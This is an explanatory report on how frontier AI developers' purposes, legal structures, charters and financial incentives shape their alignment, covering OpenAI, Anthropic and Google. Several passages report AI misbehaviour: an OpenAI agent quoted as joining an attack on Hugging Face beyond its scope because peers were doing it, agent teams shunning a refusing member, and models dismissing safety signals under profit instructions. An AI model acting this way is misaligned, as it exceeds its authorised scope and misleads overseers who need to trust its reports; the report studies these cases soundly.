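# Aligning the organisations that develop AI and the bodies that oversee them

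## What it means for an AI developer to be aligned

Organisational alignment is the degree to which an organisation's decisions match what its purpose requires, especially when keeping to that purpose requires sacrifice. The term borrows from AI alignment, the technical work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. It matters for AI because a few companies, usually called frontier developers, train the most capable models, and some of them have committed to goals other than profit. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's stated mission, for instance, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Boards, trusts, investors, staff, outside examiners and governments all have some influence over frontier developers, though how much varies greatly.

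Even a technically aligned model is only as good as what its developer wants. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the bad principal problem: if the party that a system obeys means to misuse it, better alignment makes the misuse more effective. Casper, in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, argues that technical alignment can be enough for safety only if no catastrophe arises from the combined effects of many systems and actors, and the people in control are reliably benevolent and responsible. Casper compares AI to nuclear technology, where reactors and warheads almost always do what their users want and the remaining danger is institutional. Researchers who replied to Casper objected that hardly anyone in the field thinks technical alignment is sufficient. They added that it is still necessary, since without it more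 and more people would end up running powerful systems indifferent to human life. Both points seem right, but neither addresses Casper's condition about the people in control.

### The chain of delegation

A series of parties stands between the public and an AI model, each making decisions on behalf of another. Economists call the party making the decisions the agent and the party it represents the principal. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines their relationship as a contract under which the principal engages the agent to perform a service and gives it some authority to decide. The principal–agent problem is that the agent may have different interests and usually knows things the principal does not.

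LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, lists the forms this gap in knowledge can take. With hidden action, the principal cannot see whether the agent did the work faithfully. For example, a board may read that safety testing is complete but be unable to tell how thorough it was. With hidden information, the principal cannot judge the agent's abilities or character before hiring. With non-verifiability, both sides know what happened but neither can prove it to a court or regulator. LaCroix stresses that clashing interests are not sufficient for trouble between people, since a fully informed principal could write a contract that makes a selfish agent behave well. Nor are they necessary, since a badly informed principal can get a poor result even from a loyal agent.

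For a frontier developer the chain runs roughly as follows.

| Principal | Agent | What the agent receives | How the principal can correct the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Legislature | Power to make law | Elections |
| Legislature | Regulator | Power to write and enforce detailed rules | Statutes, budgets, hearings |
| Legislature and regulator | Owners, or a trust or nonprofit with control | Permission to run a company within the law | Fines, lawsuits, conditions on permits |
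| Owners, trust or nonprofit | Board of directors | Oversight of the company | Electing and removing directors |
| Board | Executives | Daily management | Pay, vetoes, dismissal |
| Executives | Staff | Research, testing, engineering | Instructions, promotion, dismissal |
| Staff | Model | Writing code, running experiments, serving users | Training, monitoring, shutdown |

Delegation is weakest between the state and the company's owners. A legislature delegates work to a regulator, but it never asked anyone to build a frontier model. Founders and investors began that work with private money, so the public is only an indirect principal. It grants the company a legal form and limits what the company may do.

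The relationship between staff and models is changing fastest. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects the developers' own figures. By November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads, rather than assists with, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Automated monitors at the company flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people review about 50. Senior staff still decide whether to launch a model or start an expensive training run, but below that level models now check the work of other models, which makes them something like principals as well as agents.

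### Legal forms and duties

How much a board may sacrifice for a purpose depends on the company's legal form. Directors and trustees owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty towards the organisation or purpose they serve. In a conventional corporation, directors ultimately owe that loyalty to the stockholders. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), a law firm briefing, states that in Delaware, the US state where many large companies incorporate, directors may consider other people's interests only so far as doing so advances the stockholders' financial interest.

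A nonprofit corporation has no owners. It can earn more than it spends, but it cannot pay the surplus out to insiders, and its directors owe a duty of loyalty to its stated purpose. For charities, a state attorney general can usually enforce that duty.

A public benefit corporation has stockholders and seeks profit, but under the Delaware Code's *§ 365. Duties of directors* (2024) its directors must balance the stockholders' returns, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Courts rarely second-guess how directors strike such a balance. Under the business judgment rule, judges presume that directors who informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake made a legitimate decision, even if it went badly. The statute gives directors of public benefit corporations similar protection.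 They can therefore give up profit for the company's stated purpose, but they have almost as much freedom to decide against it.

There is little case law on the fiduciary duties of directors of public benefit corporations. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, report that the first ruling on these duties came on 29 July 2026, thirteen years after Delaware created the form. In that case, which Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* identifies as Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park, the court held that directors who sell control of a public benefit corporation, unlike those of a conventional company, have no duty to get stockholders the best price. The ruling helps protect directors who put purpose ahead of price, but it is still unclear how a court would treat directors who do the opposite.

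### Aligned with what?

An "aligned company" can mean one that keeps to the purpose it has bound itself to in its charter or public commitments, one that does what the people who control it want, or one that serves the public interest. People often shift between these meanings, though they differ greatly.

*Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) makes a similar distinction for AI systems. A system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, and social alignment if its goals take account of the welfare of everyone it affects. In one of the paper's examples, a developer builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation, and carries on. The fault lies with the operator, because the model already does what the operator wants, and making it do so more reliably would not fix the problem.

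Better technical work can even leave the public worse off while everyone at the company acts in ways they consider sensible. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley. In a made-up example, a launch brings the developer 10 and its users another 5, while an accident would cause society a loss of 200, of which the developer would bear 50. The developer gains on average from launching if the chance of an accident is below 20%, because 20% of 50 is 10. Society gains only if the chance is below 7.5%, because 7.5% of 200 is 15, the combined benefit to the developer and users. If researchers cut the risk from 40% to 10%, the developer launches a product it would otherwise have withheld, and the launch does more harm than good on average.

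A company's stated purpose is the most useful standard for judging it, mainly because the company chose it and put it in writing. Employees took jobs and donors gave money relying on it. The wishes of those in control are a poor standard, since a company that follows them can drop its purpose whenever those people change their minds. The public interest is the standard that ultimately matters, but people disagree about what it is. A company can also keep faithfully to a purpose that is bad for the public. LaCroix asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost, and the same question applies to companies with little change.

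### A working definition

No standard measure of organisational alignment exists, and the working definition that follows is this report's own. The shortfall of a decision is the value, by the organisation's purpose, of the best option available, minus the value, by the same purpose, of the option chosen:

*shortfall = V(best available option) − V(chosen option)*

An organisation is well aligned if its shortfalls stay small, especially on decisions where its purpose conflicts with its own advantage.

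| Option | Worth to the company | Worth by its purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 10 | 4 |
| Wait | 6 | 9 |

A company that launches falls short of the purpose by 5 (9 minus 4) and gains 4 for itself (10 minus 6). That gain is the size of the temptation, so fines or rewards must shift the company's payoff by more than 4 to change its decision. A very large shortfall can come with a small temptation, and in such cases small fines or rewards should be enough.

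The shortfall also depends on which options are considered. If the company could first release the model to a few vetted users, and this were worth 7 to the company and 10 by its purpose, then launching now would fall short of the best option by 6, and even waiting would fall short by 1. A board that hears only about launching now and waiting will not learn that waiting falls short.

The values are those that the decision-makers could have worked out at the time. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives the reason in the case of AI systems: if every harmful outcome counts as misalignment, the word becomes an explanation for any failure and nobody can test it. Negligence law likewise judges an act by what a person could have known beforehand. In the example, the 4 for launching might be an average over an 80% chance of a good result worth 10 and a 20% chance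 of a disaster worth −20. Even if the launch goes well and yields more than the 9 from waiting, as it would four times out of five, the decision to launch still fell short by 5.

The closest earlier concept is what Jensen and Meckling call residual loss, the value a principal loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would serve the principal best. They count it as one cost of delegation, along with what the principal spends on monitoring and what the agent spends on guarantees of good behaviour. The shortfall excludes those other two costs, so a company could reduce it with checks that cost more than they save. Jensen and Meckling also warn against treating a firm as a person with intentions. They say a firm's behaviour, like a market's, results from many people's conflicting aims. The definition still applies, because it compares options against a written purpose and doesn't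 assume that the firm has intentions.

Grietzer (2024) raises a more awkward objection in *The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’*, an essay for the AI Objectives Institute, a research group. Grietzer is wary of adding an "institutional alignment problem" to the technical one, because the phrase suggests that good institutions are those in which people jointly carry out a goal fixed in advance. This objection is fair against anyone who thinks "benefit humanity" assigns a number to every option. It has less force when someone has to compare only two or three options, because a purpose will often rank those without settling how much better one is than another. Korinek and Balwit similarly think that society's preferences can provide a partial ranking at most. Where a purpose ranks nothing, the shortfall is undefined, and the problem is the wording of the purpose.

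### Where shortfalls come from

Four kinds of cause could produce the same premature launch.

If a developer's charter states its goal vaguely, managers look for something they can count, perhaps the number of users, and work to that instead. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful when people make it a target. The effect is familiar in machine learning, where Großmann cites experiments in which optimising harder for a stand-in score first raised and then lowered the quality it stood for. Published scores for AI companies are open to the same effect.

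A company's incentives may conflict with its purpose. Its executives may know that waiting would better serve that purpose, but launch anyway because launching pays more. Over years of market pressure, a company can gradually lose its social commitments, which the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call amoral drift.

The ways of correcting an AI developer's mistakes may be weak. A director, engineer or official may foresee a mistake but lack the information, standing or votes to prevent it.

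Or people may simply err. Everyone wants to serve the purpose, and they misread the evidence in front of them. (A sound decision that turns out badly is bad luck and has no shortfall.)

These causes call for different remedies, such as a better charter, new pay rules or better reporting to the board. In practice the causes are hard to tell apart, because incentives affect how people interpret evidence. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) reports a similar effect in language models, which were more likely to dismiss safety signals when instructed to pursue profit. The effect appeared only when the signals were ambiguous, and the experiments used a simple scenario with one document per trial. But a board most needs advice when signals are ambiguous. If such models summarise reports as they pass up through a company, directors could mistake the effect of a profit incentive for an honest judgement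 that nothing was wrong.

### Above and below the company

A company can fix all its own shortfalls and still achieve little. If it delays a launch and a rival goes ahead, the public may be no safer. Hou and Green (2023), in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, treat this as a general feature of the problem. They distinguish individual, organisational, national and global levels, each of which can affect those above and below it. Their example is social media moderation. Companies rank posts by engagement because engagement sells advertising, and this polarises users. American law places few requirements on these companies, so one that obeys every rule can still do damage, including abroad, and Hou and Green point to the attacks on minorities in Myanmar. Lower levels can also influence higher ones, as when users' complaints change a company's policy or when European privacy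 law changes practice worldwide.

In an appendix they compare alignment at one level only to squeezing a water balloon: the problem bulges out somewhere else. They add that helping governments to align their populations with the state would strengthen autocracies. That remark exposes a limit of the framework, since levels can agree with one another on something bad. Hou and Green offer it as a way to diagnose misalignment, and it contains no rule for deciding which level should give way. (A related programme, which Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, set out, would align AI systems and institutions together.)

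In *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, Weyl, Evans and White use the term reverse alignment for redesigning institutions, norms and skills so that societies can use AI safely and share its benefits. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system will deliver less than it could, or do serious harm, if the institutions around it are unprepared. For example, firms may reorganise work faster than people can retrain, and models may produce text and code faster than anyone can verify it. States and large organisations may also gain surveillance powers faster than citizens gain means of appeal.

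The essay's evidence is mostly historical. India's digital identity system covers more than 1.3 billion people and helped bring hundreds of millions into banking, but some of the poorest people lost food rations and pensions when authentication failed. The case supports the claim that useful technology does harm where people have no good way to contest its decisions. The stronger claim, that in bad institutions better-aligned AI is worse than badly aligned AI, needs a further premise, such as a principal with bad aims or a developer in the dangerous valley. The essay is mostly about the society that receives AI rather than the companies that make it, but it still bears on developers because legislatures and regulators are among the institutions that may be unprepared.

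### Is a company like a misaligned AI system?

The 2024 essay *Analogies between scaling labs and misaligned superintelligent AI* argues that frontier developers already show the faults that alignment researchers fear in AI systems. They pursue revenue, users and investors' approval as proxies for human welfare, conceal information through non-disclosure agreements and selective publication, and resist correction. For example, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but pressure from employees and investors brought him back and reshaped the board. Whether or not the dismissal was right, the board had the formal power to correct the company but could not make its decision last.

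An employee of Google DeepMind objected that most of these charges would apply equally to individual safety researchers. The essay's author conceded the point but replied that individuals lack the companies' money and power, and that a slightly wrong goal is far more dangerous when it is strongly optimised for. The reply is reasonable, but the concession means that the resemblance proves little by itself, because almost any agent with imperfect incentives will show some of these traits.

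Researchers can't test and repair an organisation the way they can a model. They can copy a model, run the copies through thousands of test situations, retrain it and test it again, but nobody can rerun the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023 under different charters. Evidence about organisations comes from a few cases, each shaped by particular personalities and accidents, and an organisation that goes wrong has to be repaired while it is still operating.

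Organisations have an advantage over AI systems because they act through people, who can refuse an order, testify about it or leave. This is probably part of why powerful institutions often behave tolerably well. The US Federal Reserve, for example, pursues its legal mandate of maximum employment and stable prices largely within the law. Few people would expect as much from an AI system with the same powers. But members' freedom to refuse protects an organisation's purpose only if they care about that purpose. At OpenAI, the employees' threat to leave defeated the board.

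AI agents in the same roles do not seem to provide this protection. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single AI agents with teams built from the same model on twelve business tasks, ten of which were consulting briefs based on conduct that US federal agencies had penalised. The teams met the business goals better but followed the developer's published rules of behaviour less closely. On a seven-point scale for those rules, single agents running Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher than teams, or 2.27 points higher excluding all outright refusals. When an agent in a team refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and went on without it. An AI judge did most of the scoring, though human raters found the same gap in a sample of 74 proposals. The models tested are older than those of late 2026.

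Newer agents have behaved similarly outside the laboratory. Großmann quotes an OpenAI agent that joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

According to Pistillo and colleagues, frontier developers expect that in 2027 or 2028 AI agents will begin to build their successors without any human direction or review. A company in that position would have few human researchers left who could refuse, testify or leave. Outsiders could also, for the first time, copy much of the company and test it in bulk, if the company allowed it.

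## Stating what the organisation is for

If a company's stated purpose doesn't favour any option over another, no decision can fall short of it, so the wording matters a lot. Frontier developers usually state their purpose in a sentence or two of a legal document, and in charters and principles that are more detailed but less binding.

### OpenAI's certificate and Charter

OpenAI's most binding statement of its purpose is in the certificate of incorporation of OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that has run its business since October 2025. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* quotes the mission, which is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", partly by doing or funding AI research. Directors may balance this mission against stockholders' returns, except on safety and security, where they must consider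 only the mission.

The Charter that OpenAI published in 2018 is more specific. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In it, OpenAI also promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Few companies name a circumstance in which they would give up their main business to help a competitor. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* attributes most of the Charter to Dario Amodei. He now runs Anthropic, which is one of the projects more likely to qualify for that help.

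The promise would be hard to apply because OpenAI itself judges whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is to building AGI. A company convinced of its own good intentions will seldom conclude that a competitor is both safe enough and ahead. Two developers at the same stage could each decide that the promise did not apply, even though it was meant to prevent close races.

It is also unclear whether the promise still stands. In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) set out five new principles and left the promise out. He pledged openness about when, how and why the principles change, but did not mention the Charter or explain the omission. The closest he came to the promise was an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with other AGI projects on safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside,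 and in June OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five new principles. But the Charter was still on the company's website that month, and under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI must publish it as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the use of those principles among the state's conditions for not opposing the restructuring. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, asked OpenAI to confirm that it remains committed to the promise.

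OpenAI's mission is worded more weakly than its Charter but has stronger legal protection. To change the mission in its certificate, OpenAI needs written approval from the nonprofit that controls it, and the nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting. Neither rule mentions the Charter. OpenAI would not have to ask anyone before dropping the Charter's main promise, though an attorney general could still argue that doing so breaks the 2025 agreement.

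The press paid more attention to OpenAI's tax filings. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company eventually removed the word "safely". Willison (2026) compared the versions in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* and found that OpenAI cut the mission to a single sentence in its filing for 2024. The previous version, quoted in Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, had also described the company as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

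This probably matters less than the headlines suggested. A tax filing describes the mission but does not govern the directors, and the certificate's rule on safety decisions is stronger than the deleted adverb. The rule's strength depends on which decisions concern safety, and Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has never publicly explained how it draws the line. Under the California memorandum, every decision of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee is a safety matter, so what counts as safety depends largely on what the committee takes up. If directors treat a hurried launch as a commercial question, they can again weigh stockholders' returns.

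### Anthropic and Google

The May 2026 version of Anthropic's certificate, which CNA quotes, states the company's public benefit as "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". The 2021 original, which Willison also found, aimed at humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Neither version forbids anything specific, and most of the constraint comes from the word "responsibly".

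Anthropic's stated purpose is an activity, developing AI, whereas OpenAI's is an outcome. OpenAI could fulfil its mission by helping another organisation succeed, and its Charter explicitly allows for this. Anthropic's directors would find it harder to justify giving up AI development permanently, though a temporary pause could well count as responsible.

Anthropic's directors interpret the clause and weigh it against the other interests they must consider. Experts told Boston 25 News that this leaves wide leeway in deciding how to measure the benefit. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* counted 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose" in the company's prospectus. The prospectus also warns investors that Anthropic may not achieve that purpose. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors would still have to follow the clause even if the special share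 that elects most of them passed to someone with no commitment to the mission.

Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, is a conventional corporation, and its certificate permits any lawful business. Google featured the motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the motto never had legal force. In 2018 Google promised in its AI principles not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. This promise was more specific than anything in Anthropic's certificate, but Google needed no outsider's consent to drop it in February 2025.

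| Text | What it forbids | What it leaves open | Who interprets it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's certificate | Weighing stockholders' returns in safety decisions | What benefits humanity, and which decisions concern safety | Directors, with attorneys general watching | The company, if the nonprofit approves and notifies California |
| OpenAI's Charter | Racing a safety-minded rival that is close to AGI | Which rivals qualify, and how close is close | OpenAI | Apparently OpenAI alone |
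| Anthropic's certificate | Nothing specific | What counts as responsible, and how much profit to give up | Directors | Board and stockholders, with the founders holding 50.1% of votes on most matters |
| Alphabet's certificate | Nothing beyond the law | Almost everything | Directors | Board and stockholders |

Stockholders of a public benefit corporation can sue its board for neglecting the stated benefit if they own at least 2% of the stock or $2 million worth. No one else can, even though OpenAI and Anthropic both say they exist for the benefit of humanity. According to CNA, the law also doesn't require an independent audit of whether a company keeps to its mission.

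### Why no wording settles every case

Better drafting would help only up to a point, for reasons that *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) takes from the economics of contracts. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every circumstance, in terms a court could enforce. No real contract is complete, because people cannot foresee every circumstance, drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify some of the things that matter.

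The paper treats the reward that designers give an AI system as a contract of the same kind. Suppose a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room quickly, and someone puts a vase in its path. The designers never mentioned vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker on the same terms would walk around it, because people fill gaps in their instructions using law, custom and their sense of what the employer would want.

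A company's stated purpose has the same gaps. The 2018 Charter covers the case of a single project approaching AGI ahead of OpenAI. It gives no guidance for several rivals at a similar stage, or for a careful rival backed by an authoritarian government. Contract law has centuries of precedent for filling such gaps, but very few cases show how public benefit corporation law applies, as CNA notes, and judges leave directors wide discretion. In practice, the directors' own reading is usually final.

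Economists call the power to decide whatever a contract leaves open the residual right of control. Whoever holds it in effect sets the organisation's purpose, and can change its policies without rewording its stated mission. For example, Altman writes in his post that OpenAI was once nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, its 2019 language model. He now calls that worry misplaced and says it led the company to "iterative deployment", which means releasing successive models so that society can adapt to each. Withholding a model and releasing it are close to opposite policies, and OpenAI has defended both under the same mission.

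Purpose clauses are still useful because they can exclude certain reasons even when they don't dictate the answer, as OpenAI's certificate does with stockholders' returns. More detail is not always better. If the Charter's trigger were automatic, OpenAI might have to hand its research to a rival that had looked careful two years earlier but no longer was. It would be more useful to settle in advance who decides whether a rival qualifies. OpenAI could name an independent panel, give it access to the relevant forecasts, and publish its findings. The promise would still be vague, but people could tell when the company had broken it.

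### Better descriptions of what people value

Edelman and colleagues trace part of the problem to how institutions record what people care about. Their main example is a social network. A user wants meaningful connection with other people. The recommendation system cannot observe connection, so it tracks engagement. The company turns engagement into daily active users, and the market turns those into quarterly revenue. Each measure is cruder than the one before, and nobody can tell from the revenue whether users found friendship or scrolled compulsively. AI developers could lose information in a similar way if a student's wish to understand a subject became a favourable rating, then a renewed subscription, then revenue.

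The paper compares three ways of representing values. One is to record preferences, or which options people rank above others, as economists do and as developers do when they train models on human ratings. But a ranking doesn't show why people chose as they did. Someone who puts work before family produces the same ranking whether they do so out of ambition or under pressure, and an addict's choices appear in it just as anyone else's do.

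Another way to state a purpose is in free text, such as a mission statement or a list of principles for a chatbot. Text can express anything, but it often gives little help with a particular case. If a student asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to be helpful could justify giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the concepts instead. Edelman and colleagues also class OpenAI's Model Spec as free text, though it sets goals for the company's models rather than for the company itself. They don't count the law as free text, because it comes with precedents and procedures for interpreting it. By that standard, the purpose of a public benefit corporation is still mostly free text, and would become more like law as courts decided more cases.

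The paper's own proposal is "thick" models of value, which, like a grammar, impose a structure on what can count as a value without dictating which values people should hold. A thick model might admit only things people see as part of living well, and exclude mere means such as getting rich. It might also record the reasons for a value, the practices it belongs to, and what would make another value an improvement on it. For example, an assistant whose user asked about health would try to find out whether the user wanted a long life or an energetic one.

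A good representation, on this account, passes three tests. It resists distortion, so that a passing fad or an addiction isn't counted as a value. It can express what people value together, such as trust within a community. And it applies to situations nobody anticipated, because it includes reasons. The last test is the most useful for judging a charter. "Benefits all of humanity" comes with no reasons, so it offers little help in a new case. But the Charter gives a reason for the promise to assist a rival, which is that OpenAI feared a race that left no time for safety precautions. That reason suggests the promise should also apply when two developers are equally far along, though the wording doesn't clearly cover that case.

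Edelman and colleagues concede that the thick approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations. The best-developed one they describe is a study by Klingefjord and colleagues, in which a chatbot asked Americans what they would pay attention to when choosing how ChatGPT should respond in hard cases, such as when a Christian girl is considering an abortion. Some participants who began by quoting the Bible ended up naming considerations such as the chance to consult trusted mentors. Participants then judged which values were wiser in a given situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a graph. In a representative sample, 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won. That is impressive on such a divisive question, but the study measured whether people accepted a procedure, and none of them stood to lose money from the outcome.

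A company stands to lose money, and it may already understand what its users value. The developer in Korinek and Balwit's example knew that its recommendation model was polarising people and kept it running. That developer didn't need a richer description of its users' values, but a regulator or a large customer might have found one useful, since outsiders can't easily reward or punish what nobody has described.

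One of the paper's proposals does address interests directly. AI-enabled intermediaries would bargain on behalf of thousands of consumers and pay suppliers, including makers of AI assistants, according to how much their customers' lives improved. This could influence even a company that did not care about that improvement, because it would change what the company earns. But the proposal requires a measure of wellbeing that suppliers cannot game, which the paper lists as an open problem. Suppliers would also have to accept such contracts while ordinary subscriptions still pay well. Thick models are therefore likely to help most where someone with power over the company already wants to hold it to its purpose.

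### Who should choose the purpose

Founders normally write the first version, because there is hardly anyone else to ask at that stage. They can commit to something unusual, such as the promise to assist a rival, which a committee of investors would probably not have proposed. But a handful of people then decide what "benefit" means for everyone else. In his post, Altman himself calls for democratic processes to make key decisions about AI, so that AI labs do not make them alone, and a lab's purpose seems to be one of those decisions.

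Courts can enforce a company's purpose but cannot replace it with a better one. Attorneys general have a little more influence. In 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured the rule on safety decisions and made OpenAI's for-profit company adopt the nonprofit's mission unchanged. The Delaware Department of Justice describes its attorney general as the representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". This is better than having no representative, but only voters in Delaware, a state of about a million people, elect the attorney general.

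The remaining option is to ask the public. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) describes proposals for citizens' assemblies to draft the principles that AI systems must follow. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) goes further and proposes aligning firms and governments, as well as AI, with what it calls the will of humanity. It defines this as every person's considered judgements about all possible futures, and represents it as a table with a row for each person. Someone has to choose a rule for combining the rows into a decision, and the paper takes no position on which rule is right.

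The choice of rule can decide the outcome. Suppose three people rate two options out of ten:

| | Launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 6 | 5 |
| Second person | 6 | 5 |
| Third person | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 13 | 19 |

A majority prefers launching, but waiting has the higher total, so a company that chooses between majority rule and the highest total after seeing the table can determine the answer. It can also do so by choosing whom to ask. Konya and colleagues suggest that an institution should answer to the people it affects, which for a frontier developer could mean nearly everyone.

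*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults in 2023 how an AI system should behave. The participants were broadly representative by age, gender, income and region. They used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements and add their own, and contributed 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The researchers removed irrelevant statements, merged duplicates, and turned the statements with broad support across opinion groups into principles. About half of the ideas overlapped with the principles Anthropic had written for its own models. A small model trained on the public's principles performed as well at language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias.

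Anthropic did not adopt the public's version as a whole, but for Claude 3, released in 2024, it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities. Edelman and colleagues criticise the method for producing statements that are hard to apply, such as "The AI should be fun". A more serious limitation is that Anthropic asked participants only how a model should behave, not how fast the company should develop AI or how much profit it should give up for safety. Anthropic also chose the question and the population, and remained free to ignore the answers.

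Public input would carry more weight if a developer committed beforehand to adopt the results or explain publicly why it had not. A more modest role for the public would let founders write the purpose but not weaken it without the consent of someone who answers to the public. California's right to 21 days' notice is a step in this direction, though it gives the attorney general time to object but no veto.

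## How money and competition change what a developer pursues

A company with a clear purpose may still abandon it if its owners or staff would profit, or if careful companies keep losing to careless ones. Economists analysed most of these pressures with other industries in mind.

### Amoral drift

*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) explains how a company can do harm that most of its shareholders oppose. In their model, shareholders care about harm to others only when they feel responsible for it, and selling a few shares hardly feels like a decision about how to run the company.

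Suppose a company has 1 million shares, and a bidder offers $1 more per share than the market price. The bidder plans to run the company in a way that does $3 million of harm to outsiders. Shareholders count each dollar of harm to others as a loss of 50 cents to themselves. A sole owner would refuse the offer, because the $1 million gain is less than the $1.5 million loss.

Someone with 100 shares would gain $100. In the model, small shareholders feel responsible for harm in proportion to their holding, here a ten-thousandth of $1.5 million, or $150. A vote matters only when it decides the outcome, so in a vote on the sale this shareholder would weigh $100 against $150 and vote no. But the bidder may be able to buy the shares without a vote. If one small holder's decision to sell decides the outcome once in 100,000 cases, the harm counts for $0.0015 against the $100. (Even someone who felt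 responsible for all of the harm would count it at only $15.) So the shareholder sells, and so do all the others who would have voted no.

No equally strong pressure pushes companies to give up profit to avoid causing harm. A company might earn $150 by polluting or $100 by staying clean. A buyer who wanted to clean it up would have to pay $150 for a company that would then be worth $100, and would probably prefer to let someone else take the loss.

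Hart and Zingales concede that this drift "may be less serious than it once was", because American takeover defences now usually force a bidder to win a vote. They think the remaining danger is that boards wrongly believe the law obliges them to maximise the share price. Directors of a public benefit corporation have less excuse for this mistake. A hostile takeover is also an unlikely threat to Anthropic, whose founders hold most of the votes on most matters. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* put the company's value at about $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026. Shareholders don't always push for profit either. Hart and Zingales's later paper, *The New Corporate Governance*, describes a dramatic rise in shareholder engagement on environmental and social issues, sometimes in favour of actions that may lower the share price.

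### Staff and suppliers who own shares

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, gives a different explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic designed their structures to protect their boards from shareholders. But like most start-ups they had little cash, so they gave shares to the staff and suppliers they depended on. The article calls these groups superstakeholders. They want profit as much as any investor does, and they can also cripple the company by resigning or withholding computing power. Shares also make gambles more attractive to employees. Those who receive only a salary tend to prefer a stable employer, because they could lose their jobs if a gamble failed and would earn little if it succeeded.

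The article's main evidence is the failed dismissal of Altman in November 2023, during which investors began pulling out of a planned purchase of staff shares. Its account of motives is explicitly speculative. Staff may have backed Altman because they trusted him, or because they thought the board had blundered.

The sums have grown much larger since then. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* reports that more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, and that about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each. Staff sold about $7 billion more in August 2026, and Walter's *OpenAI-Aktie* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself bought those shares.

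Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026) reports from the company's filing that holders of Anthropic options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September. That is about $22 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees, although some holders have left and the filing doesn't show how the gains are distributed. The chief financial officer received 14 million options in 2024. If he still holds them all, each $1 rise in the share price is worth $14 million to him.

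These figures are evidence that staff have a strong interest in the share price, but not that they act on it. Selling shares weakens that interest. Someone who has cashed out $30 million can afford to resign, and loses less if the company delays a product. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the first results, so the pressure on early employees will probably ease in 2027. Staff may be most determined to protect the share price when they own a lot of stock and can't yet sell it, as was true of many at OpenAI in 2023.

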